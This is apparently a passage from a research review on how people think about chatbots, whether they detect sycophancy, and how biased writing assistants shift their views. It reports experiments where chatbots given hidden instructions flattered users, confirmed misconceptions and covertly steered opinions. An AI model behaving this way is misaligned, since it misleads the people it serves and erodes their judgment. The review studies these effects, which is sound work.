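Some users see a chatbot as part of the company that made it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States who had used chatbots. Each participant used both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT to go through the steps of booking a hotel in New York, stopping just before the final request. Gemini searched Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used the travel site Expedia. Participants then drew diagrams of where their information went, and the researchers sorted their accounts into four mental models.

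| Mental model | The company's place in it | Participants, for Gemini | Participants, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | The chatbot does the main work and exchanges information with the company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window through which the user deals with the company | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | The chatbot and the company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | The company is absent, and the chatbot deals directly with the booking service | 9 | 21 |

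The Representation model is the furthest from the mirror belief. One participant who held it said that "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google", and that Google used the data "to sell us more stuff". Recognizing the company behind the chatbot doesn't always make people suspicious, though. Another participant with this model was fairly comfortable giving Gemini her payment details because she already knew Google, while a third refused because of Google's record on privacy.

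None of the 21 participants included OpenAI in their account of ChatGPT. A user who forgets about the company seems unlikely to ask what it wants, even if she has never thought of a chatbot as a mirror. But the exercise was about personal data and hotel bookings, so someone could leave OpenAI out of her diagram and still think it influences what ChatGPT says. Participants had also seen Expedia's logo in ChatGPT, which gave them an obvious place to draw the next arrow.

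All but one of the participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link this to participants' simpler mental model of ChatGPT. But in their results for individual participants, nine people held the Agent model for both chatbots, and eight of those nine had concerns about Gemini, compared with three about ChatGPT. Since these nine held the same model for both, something else, perhaps Google's reputation, probably accounts for much of the difference.

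### Mirrors that researchers build

The metaphor is much more common in some academic research. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 human-computer interaction papers about AI and people's sense of self, published between 2013 and July 2025. It classifies 54 of them as treating AI as an "intimate mirror", meaning a system that takes part in a user's inner dialogue and reflects her feelings, memories or perspectives. A paper could belong to several categories, and more of them treated AI as a collaborative partner (88) or a bounded tool (69).

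These numbers describe what researchers design and study, so they are weak evidence of what users believe. The reviewers also chose papers about the self, where mirrors are an obvious metaphor.

The "mirrors" in these papers are rarely passive. One system, NoRe, turns a user's journal entries into personalised music to help her recognise emotions she hadn't noticed. Another, ReminiBuddy, has two characters that talk to the user about her memories. The younger one brings up happy memories, and the older one encourages more contemplative conversations. The user supplies the memories, but the designers decided how each character would use them, so neither character is purely a mirror.

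Users may not experience a system as its designer intended. The reviewers describe a study in which people read letters from an AI version of their future selves and talked to AI agents. The participants experienced the letters as representations of themselves but often saw the agents as friends or counsellors. People may find it harder to think of a system as a reflection when it replies in conversation.

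### Where the belief could come from

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople form folk theories of chatbots. They found that people do so by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories then shape how people use chatbots. The findings concern folk theories in general, but each of the three processes could plausibly lead to the mirror belief.

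Direct experience is probably the most important source of the belief, since a user can normally vary only her own input and may think it caused every change she sees. Comparisons with familiar objects can also encourage the belief. A participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues compared AI to a calculator that "still needs input to have an accurate output". People normally blame themselves when a calculator gives a wrong answer, and they may do the same with chatbots. Terminology can contribute too, since a user who hears that a chatbot "learns" may think that it is learning from her. Another participant said that AI works like a child who "absorbs and learns from those around it".

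Advice on writing prompts could also encourage the belief. If a guide tells users to fix bad answers by rewriting their prompts, they may infer that bad answers are their own fault. A chatbot that says it has no opinions of its own might have a similar effect. Testing these guesses would require comparing the beliefs of people who had and hadn't seen such advice or statements. Some people may blame themselves without any advice. In a study in *AI-Mediated Self*, some children blamed themselves when AI-generated portraits got their age or gender wrong.

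The way people present chatbots can affect beliefs about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that calling the models companions changed which mental abilities people thought the models had. Much of the publicity for chatbots makes them sound impressive, which probably doesn't suggest a mirror. In *Ask Me Anything!*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent technology figures, and articles in the *New York Times*. He concluded that these figures and excited media coverage together created the hype around chatbots such as ChatGPT. His material shows what the public was told, but not what people believed as a result.

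### Why the methods give different answers

An open question such as "What is AI like?" mostly captures the first idea that comes to mind. Suppose a share *b* of people hold the mirror belief. Let *m* be the chance that a believer gives a mirror metaphor, and *f* the chance that anyone else does, perhaps because she means a mirror of humanity. The share of mirror metaphors will then be

*bm* + (1 − *b*)*f*

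If 30% of people hold the belief but only 10% of them express it this way, and *f* is 1%, the result is 3.7%. If only 5% hold the belief but half of them express it, the result is about 3.5%. Both are close to the 3.6% that Cheng and colleagues found, so we can't tell from their figure whether the belief is rare or just seldom the first thing people mention.

Fixed-choice questions can reveal beliefs that people wouldn't have mentioned on their own, but only if those beliefs are among the options. The Searchlight survey didn't offer the mirror belief as an option, so it would have found no believers even if everyone held it. Adding an option such as "The answer depends on what you type" would probably produce a very high figure, because the statement is true and many people who know about other influences would agree with it.

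Interviewers can ask people what they mean, but they reach far fewer people than surveys do. Participants may also work out a theory for the first time while answering, or lack the words for it. People interviewed in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who says a chatbot "thinks" hasn't necessarily decided that it has a mind.

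One person can also hold several theories at once. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 12 of the 21 participants had different mental models of the two chatbots within a single interview. The Searchlight survey suggests that people also combine ideas from different theories. According to Mishra's blog, 39% knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, but only 28% knew that it answers by guessing words. So at least 11% were right about the training but wrong about the answers. They may have thought that the chatbot stores what it reads and looks it up later.

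A person may use different theories of chatbots depending on what she is trying to explain. She might think of a database when she checks a date, a mirror when the chatbot improves her own plan, and the company when it recommends a product. Shi and colleagues showed people manipulative replies and found that participants explained the replies differently, and that their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. The same person might blame the designers for an advertisement but herself for a vague answer.

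Researchers could measure the belief more directly by showing people a specific answer and asking, "If the company had given the chatbot different hidden instructions, could the same question have got a different answer?" Anyone who holds the strict form of the belief should say no. A follow-up question about how much of the answer came from the user's own wording could identify people who hold a looser form of it. Researchers could then repeat both questions for a fact, a piece of advice and a product recommendation, to see whether each person's replies stay the same.

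## Whether users notice sycophancy

A chatbot's agreement is evidence only if the chatbot agrees more often when the user is right than when she is wrong. Suppose a user is 60% sure that her tenancy agreement lets her keep a cat. She asks an adviser who agrees with 80% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. If the adviser agrees, she should become 80% sure:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

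If the adviser disagrees, her confidence should drop to 30%. A chatbot that agrees with 95% of claims, right or wrong, should leave it at 60%.

A user who mistakes this chatbot for the adviser will become 80% sure for no good reason. If she rephrases the question and counts each new yes as fresh evidence, she will be about 91% sure after the second yes and 97% sure after the third.

To notice the sycophancy, she has to realise that the chatbot would have agreed with her even if she had been wrong. One answer is very weak evidence of that. If she starts out thinking there is an even chance that she is talking to the agreeable chatbot rather than the adviser, one agreement raises that chance only to 61%. If it agrees with five unrelated claims, each of which she was 60% sure of, the chance rises to 91%, but only if she has been keeping count.

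Sycophancy researchers have mostly not asked people whether they think of chatbots as mirrors, but the calculation suggests what to look for in people's behaviour. A chatbot's agreement should make people surer of themselves if they see it as an independent judge, but not if they see it as a mirror. Those who see it as a judge may also think better of it after it agrees with them.

### True examples that mislead

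A chatbot can also support a mistaken belief by choosing examples that fit it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how this would affect a perfectly rational user who doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. They then ran an experiment with a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to guess the rule behind them.

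Suppose a user in the puzzle is 70% sure that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and 30% sure that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose also that only a fifth of the sequences allowed by the true rule go up by two. A chatbot that drew examples at random from the true rule would refute her guess four times out of five. A sycophantic chatbot instead offers 8, 10, 12 because it fits her guess. If she treats this as a random draw, she becomes 92% sure of the wrong rule, and a second example of the same kind takes her to 98%. Both examples follow the true rule, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked them.

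Batista and Griffiths proved a more general result. Let *p*(*h*) be how strongly users believe a hypothesis *h*, and suppose that they name each hypothesis to the chatbot with that same probability. If a user names *h*\*, the chatbot produces an example *d* with probability *p*(*d* | *h*\*). Across all users, *d* therefore turns up with probability Σ *p*(*d* | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\*), which is also *p*(*d*), the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, so the average belief in *h* after one example is

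Σ *p*(*d*) × [*p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)] = *p*(*h*)

where the sum is over all possible examples. In the puzzle, 76% of users would see a sequence that goes up by two and end up 92% sure of the wrong rule. The other 24% would see a sequence that refutes it. The average is still 70%, so most users have become more confident but the group is no closer to the truth. (If every user named the rule she thought likelier, they would all end up at 92%, and the group would be further from it.) Had the examples come from the true rule, rational users would eventually have found it.

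The user is mistaken only about where the examples come from. Someone who held the strict mirror belief would avoid this mistake if she applied the belief to examples as well as to praise.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds of the puzzle with a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The table shows four of the five versions of the chatbot.

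| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it liked, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without such instructions had about the same effect as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. In the fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but didn't tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. The difference between sequences that fit people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could be chance for finding the rule, but not for confidence. The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be chance. But 16% of the people who saw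 random sequences dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the drop in confidence in the random-sequence group is a little less certain.

People who thought the chatbot was reflecting their guesses back at them should not have become more confident. On average, participants did become more confident, which better fits the idea that they saw it as an independent judge. However, the researchers had introduced the chatbot as a partner in a rule-discovery game, so a player might reasonably have expected it to pick fair examples. The same person could be warier when asking a chatbot to support her own theory about something that matters to her.

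### Two chatbots, one of them sycophantic

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring whether users notice sycophancy. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning to fix two small programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. Each program contained four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each, without knowing that the researchers had altered anything.

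Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions from another model. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct one chatbot to be sycophantic. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected the student. In terms of the test for mirrors, the researchers changed *s* and kept *w* the same.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program's score. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

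The researchers also measured the students' beliefs before and after each task by asking them to rate 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Sycophancy made no significant difference to how many of their beliefs were correct. But students became less confident in their wrong beliefs after using the less sycophantic chatbot, and stayed about as confident in them after using the sycophantic one. On a score that rewards confidence in the right direction, sycophancy lowered results by about 22 points for students who used chatbots less often and about 4 for frequent users.

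Over-reliance differed even more. Bo and colleagues counted a stretch of work as over-reliance when a student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception and the student acted on the answer. Students spent about 47% of their working time this way with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," one student said after spending several rounds trying to fix irrelevant code.

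Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the two chatbots. Seven described something like sycophancy, such as more agreement or fewer new ideas. Five named other differences, including formatting and depth of explanation, and twelve said they noticed none. The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, but felt that the less sycophantic one offered more alternatives and that their program improved more with it.

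Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic does not seem to have helped students much in noticing it. Of the twelve who described everyday chatbots changing their answers to agree with users, four recognised the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. Frequent chatbot users were also no more likely to notice it, though it did less damage to their beliefs. They may have had protective habits, such as asking for alternatives, that worked even when they didn't notice the sycophancy.

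Seven out of 24 is 29%, but with so few people the true figure for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to get to know a chatbot, so longer use might raise the figure. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people on Reddit have devised their own tests, such as giving ChatGPT deliberately flawed logic. But the researchers who ran the student study think their design may have exaggerated the contrast between the chatbots, which should have made it easier to spot than in ordinary use. They had also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot plenty to agree with.

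### Blaming the prompt

Some students noticed a chatbot had been less useful and blamed themselves. One believed he had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because he had asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because he had not asked open-ended questions. Bo and colleagues write that many participants explained the differences this way, but they don't give a number.

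Even students who recognised the sycophancy could blame themselves for it. One of the seven said, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." Another said the chatbot "just validated my ideas, but it could have been the way I prompted".

These comments are the most direct evidence for the first premise of the argument about steering, that a believer attributes any slant she notices to her own wording. They are especially useful because the researchers knew what actually caused the slant. Students' questions contained misconceptions about equally often with both chatbots, so worse questions are unlikely to explain why one chatbot confirmed so many more misconceptions.

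The students were partly right to blame their prompts. In pilot tests, Bo and colleagues found that the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked open-ended questions, so a student who asked for alternatives would probably have got some. But the other chatbot corrected students without being asked, and a better prompt would only have worked around an instruction that the students didn't know about.

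The comments support the premise less well in other respects. Nobody asked these students whether they thought of chatbots as mirrors. The one who said he hadn't asked for alternatives also said that if he was wrong, the chatbot "should correct me", as one would expect of a teacher. So people can blame their own prompts without holding the mirror belief. The premise also covers slants of any kind, and a user's wording explains agreement better than it explains other slants. A student whose chatbot kept recommending one company's software might have found it harder to blame himself.

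Blaming the prompt did not make students discount the chatbot's agreement, which is the supposed benefit of the mirror belief. The student who expected correction had relied too much on the sycophantic chatbot, although he could see afterwards that it had simply told him he was right. The student who blamed his uninformed questions said that in everyday life "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt", yet he was among the twelve who noticed no difference. Both seem to have thought that their wording determined how much help they got, without concluding that the chatbot's agreement was worthless.

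### Advice about conflicts

A student who is debugging can run the program to see whether it works, but a person who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister has no such check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the one on metaphors, tested what sycophancy does in such cases. It first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often.

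The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, depending on the group. Participants whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

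Participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more. The researchers measured performance trust, which is close to what this reference calls trust in competence, and moral trust, which is close to trust in motive. In the live chats, performance trust was 8% higher and moral trust 9% higher for the agreeing chatbot than for the disagreeing one.

These comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from agreement. The other chatbot told people that they had behaved badly, which could have lowered their ratings of themselves and of the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that people may see agreement where a chatbot has offered none. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, and participants perceived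 both as intended. People can evidently tell that a chatbot agrees with them when researchers ask, but it is harder to tell whether it would have agreed with anyone.

### A mirror or an independent judge?

Cheng and colleagues also showed 801 people replies written by AI, but told some of them that a person had written the reply. Anyone who thinks that chatbots are mirrors and people are not should give less weight to agreement from a chatbot. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower. But the agreement changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount.

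This counts against the idea that many people discount a chatbot's agreement as a reflection. It doesn't prove that they took the chatbot for a judge, because agreement might feel good whatever people believe about its source. Sycophancy had larger effects on participants who thought the source of the reply was more objective, which is stronger evidence that they saw it as a judge. These participants felt more in the right and were less willing to make repairs. But the researchers did not control how objective the source seemed, and participants who enjoyed being told they were right might have called it objective for that reason.

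Some people describe chatbots as impartial. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) quotes a user who said that a chatbot's responses were "based on analysis and data, not human emotions". Participants in the live chats called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair", but they mentioned objectivity about equally often after talking to the disagreeing one, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. This suggests that people already assume chatbots in general are objective before the conversation starts, and that a chatbot's agreement doesn't weaken that assumption.

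*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political subjects, such as gun control and abortion, with chatbots that either affirmed or challenged their views. Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. One short conversation also changed their opinions slightly. According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

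A mirror believer might also call an agreeing chatbot unbiased, since she thinks it adds nothing of its own, but its agreement should not make her more certain of her view. Someone who sees the chatbot as a judge has a reason to call it unbiased and become more certain when it agrees, and to suspect it of bias when it disagrees. Suppose she is 90% sure of her view and thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is biased against it, in which case it would agree only 20% of the time. If it is not biased, she expects it to behave like the adviser in the cat example. The chance that it is biased then rises to 26% if it disagrees with her and falls to 3% if it agrees. Her reasoning is consistent, but she has not considered that it might be biased in her favour. One student in the debugging study reacted similarly, rating the less sycophantic chatbot as less reliable because it had contradicted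 him about an error, even though it was right.

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated agreement from the facts that usually come with it. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or challenged the participant (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The agreeing chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeing one when both gave facts, but not when neither did. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

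This result makes it less likely that pleasant words alone swayed people in these political conversations. It also limits how much the mirror belief could help. If a believer ignores "you're absolutely right" but accepts four true facts that favour her opinion, she has discounted only the part that had little effect on attitudes. To protect herself, she would also have to see the choice of facts as a reflection, which is difficult when the facts are new to her.

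Averages like these are also a poor guide to how any believers among the participants responded. If 5% of the people in an experiment held the mirror belief and agreement had no effect on them, the average effect would be only 5% smaller than if nobody held it. The results show that most people don't treat a chatbot's agreement as an echo of their own views, but people who believe in the mirror may still do so.

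### When agreement lowers trust

People become suspicious of some kinds of agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, which either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept a balanced position, and either complimented the participant or used a neutral tone. Moving towards the participant's opinion made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made one with a neutral tone seem more authentic and raised trust.

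An independent judge who suddenly adopts someone's opinion while praising her thoughtfulness looks as if he wants something, but without the praise he may seem to have been persuaded. If users see a chatbot as such a judge, that would explain both halves of the result. The mirror belief explains them less well, because a mirror has no sincere opinions, and a believer should expect a chatbot to adopt her view whether or not it praises her. Sun and Wang worry that neutral agreement could lead people to trust a chatbot more than it deserves. A user who relies on compliments as a warning sign would not recognize such agreement as sycophancy.

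Lower trust in a chatbot may not protect people from its sycophancy. In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like style and others in a machine-like one. Sycophancy raised moral trust less when the style was warm, but the style made no significant difference to how far participants felt in the right. So although people who compare AI to a mirror trust it slightly less, they could be just as easy to persuade that they are right.

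### What discounting would cost

Advice that favours the user's existing view can still be informative. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice with 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision, including moral and strategic ones. The AI flattered participants and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts he surveyed had not predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect.

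His results don't contradict the experiments in which sycophancy made people surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot told to take the user's side with one told to oppose the user. Rathje and colleagues also told their chatbots to agree or disagree, and found that GPT-4o without such instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Ordinary chatbots may often provide enough information to outweigh their sycophancy, although the one in the number puzzle did not. The findings do conflict on what people want, since Schwardmann's participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

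The cat example leaves out a drawback of such advice for someone who believes chatbots are mirrors. If she treats the whole answer as her own opinion repeated back to her, she will ignore the considerations in it that could have changed her mind.

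## When users take a chatbot's ideas for their own

A user can also make the opposite mistake and accept a new consideration because she thinks it was hers. Suppose she is writing to ask her daughter's school to ban phones. She types "Phones don't belong in class because", and her writing assistant suggests "they distract pupils and make bullying easier". She had only been thinking about distraction, but she agrees about bullying, accepts the suggestion and adds an example from her own schooldays. A month later she tells a friend that she has always worried about phones and bullying.

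The assistant's words complete her sentence, match her tone and support her conclusion, so there is little to show that the second reason came from someone else. Her own example makes it feel even more personal.

She could come to credit herself in two ways. She might forget that the assistant brought up bullying and guess that she thought of it. Or she might remember the suggestion perfectly well but believe that it only put her own view into words, which is what the mirror belief implies. Let *d* be the chance that she remembers where an idea came from, *c* the chance that she claims it even though she remembers, and *g* the chance that she guesses it was hers when she has forgotten. The share of the assistant's ideas that she credits to herself is then

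*dc* + (1 − *d*)*g*

If a user remembers the source of 60% of the chatbot's ideas, never claims those, and guesses that 70% of the rest were her own, she credits herself with 28% of the chatbot's ideas. If she also claims a quarter of the ideas whose source she remembers, the figure rises to 43%. Someone who held the strict mirror belief could claim all of the chatbot's ideas even if she remembered the source of every one.

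*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember the source of ideas and text that they had produced with or without a chatbot. They remembered best when they had worked without AI, and worst when the chatbot had helped with only one of the two steps, either thinking of the ideas or writing them out. When they had forgotten the source, they tended to guess that an idea was their own but that the text was the chatbot's. This may be because fluent sentences remind people of a chatbot, whereas a bare idea has no style to identify its source. A user might therefore attribute a paragraph to the chatbot but believe that she came up with its argument herself.

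### Seeing a mirror in a rewritten story

In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues studied what happens when an AI adds ideas to a personal story. They asked 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a psychotherapy technique that replaces harsh or distorted thoughts with more balanced ones.

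The researchers prompted the model to look for distortions such as all-or-nothing thinking, challenge them, and suggest actions that fitted the writer's values, while keeping the writer's style. Participants saw only the finished text, which still used "I" but could include interpretations and plans they had never expressed. They went through it aloud, marking and editing it as they liked, and the researchers then interviewed them.

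Participants saw the AI in three ways. Some saw it as a mirror. One said it was "mirroring my thoughts and feelings", though in a different way, and another felt that the suggestions were "really coming from me". Others saw it as another self, a more positive or capable version of themselves, which could be inspiring or intrusive. Still others treated it as a social actor, someone separate whose advice they could weigh up or dismiss, and one of them said, "I really don't care about what it thinks."

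According to Yang and colleagues, seeing the AI as a mirror made it easier for people to absorb its new wording, while those who saw it as a social actor often judged the wording like advice from a stranger. One participant had written about difficulties with a past relationship. The AI's version used the word "beneficial", and she said that before reading it "I had not thought about my relationship in that way". The word prompted her to consider what she had gained from the relationship. The researchers count this as an effect of the mirror, but the AI had given her a new idea rather than reflecting one she already had.

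She took in the idea without mistaking it for her own, at least during the interview, since she said that the AI "gave" her the word. She also didn't see everything the AI wrote as a reflection of herself. When the text used "I" to set her tasks, she reacted with "Why are you trying to be me?"

The link between seeing the text as a mirror and absorbing it is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers don't report how many people held each view or measure how much of the new wording each group adopted. They also think participants saw a mirror when the text closely matched their own views, and such a text would be easy to accept whether or not it seemed like a mirror. The participants were describing one piece of writing, so someone who called it a mirror might not believe that chatbots in general only reflect their users. A stronger test would give people the same text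 but vary what they believed about the AI.

The questionnaire results seem to point the other way:

| What participants rated | Scale | Average change after the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 1 to 5 | −0.61 |
| Intensity of the main emotion | up to 10 | −1.39 |
| "I believe this text represents my current self" | 1 to 5 | −1.29 |
| "I believe this text represents my aspired self" | 1 to 5 | +0.61 |
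| "I identify this text as my own writing" | 1 to 5 | −1.93 |

Participants' ratings of their ownership of the text fell by almost two points out of a possible four, and 22 of the 28 reported a drop. So most of them clearly didn't mistake the AI's version for their own work. But some drop was almost inevitable, because they first rated a text they had just written themselves. They also gave the second rating straight after reading the AI's version, when nobody could have forgotten who wrote it.

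However, the ownership question was about writing, and people can feel that a text isn't their writing but still think of its ideas as their own. That would fit participants' guesses in *The AI Memory Gap*. Yang and colleagues didn't ask participants whose ideas the text contained, or follow up later to see what they remembered.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Research on opinionated writing assistants began earlier and has involved many more people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media was good, and for the other half, that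 it was bad.

In early trials, the assistant dropped its assigned view when a writer argued strongly for the other side, and continued her argument instead. The researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which kept the suggestions in line with the assigned view. The early version behaved more like a mirror than the final one, but a user would have seen suggestions in the same grey text with either.

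Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. The assistants also affected people's stated beliefs. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Laziness can't fully explain these effects, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

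Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those with the opposite view. Most participants also didn't recognise the assistant's influence on them. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said that it had inspired or changed their argument.

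These figures measure detection only roughly, because someone might recognise that a suggestion is one-sided but still call it reasonable. The researchers also worked out who agreed with the assistant by asking people afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and the assistant had slightly shifted those answers. Still, the difference between 10% and 30% makes sense if people notice a slant mainly when it conflicts with what they want to say. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told AIhub that writing this way feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than persuasion.

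### How writers adopt a suggestion

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by having 19 people do a similar task, then interviewing them while replaying what had appeared on their screens. When a suggestion appeared, people stopped forming their own next thought and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views, then reworded it or added examples from their own lives. One participant described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

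This would explain why people feel the result is theirs. They approved each sentence, and the examples come from their own memories, but they chose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. One participant denied being influenced because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another admitted to having "deviated from my original neutral stance" but didn't mind, since he could have taken the words back. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but realised while watching the replay that the suggestions had drawn him towards fake news, mental health and harassment.

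Even rejected suggestions had effects. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments, so it had still chosen their subject. (One of the two did notice that the suggestions seemed "skewed in its agenda".)

The researchers also sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 experiment's writing sessions into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by about 4, and the odds that it appeared in the parts people wrote themselves by 1.65. If a topic would otherwise have had a 20% chance of appearing, these increases would raise that chance to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

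The figure for self-written text could mislead, because the assistant continued what people had already begun. Someone writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness, even if the suggestions had no effect on her. Comparing whole essays avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. Essays written with the critical assistant contained more about addiction and bullying than the control group's, and those written with the favourable one contained more about connecting people around the world. But these essays include text that people accepted from the assistant, so the comparisons show less clearly how much it influenced what people wrote themselves.

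### Reading the arguments without the assistant

People might change their minds simply because the suggestions contain good arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues examined this in two further experiments with 2,582 people (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, some participants wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. Others read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without help. The assistant changed people's attitudes more than the list did, moving them almost half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who had written alone. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who hadn't accepted any suggestions.

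The second experiment dealt with the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and their opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Participants who were warned beforehand that the assistant was biased shifted just as much.

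The experiments support the idea that people adopt an assistant's views without realising it, but they don't show that people credit themselves with its ideas, because nobody asked participants where each idea had come from. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several mechanisms could explain the results. People might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's arguments might come to mind more easily. People might also infer their beliefs from their own essays. This last explanation is the closest to misattribution, because it requires a writer to treat the assistant's contribution as evidence of her own opinion.

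### Influence in the chatbot's own voice

A chatbot can steer people without speaking in their voice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a hidden liberal bias, a hidden conservative bias or neither. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They discussed their initial split with the chatbot, then submitted a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

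These participants knew that the advice came from a chatbot, and 48% asked it for its opinion on the budget. So a chatbot can steer people who don't mistake its ideas for their own. Recognising the bias didn't seem to protect people either, since those who recognised it moved about as much as those who didn't. This is only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias. A participant who recognised it might also have changed her budget because she found the chatbot's reasons good.

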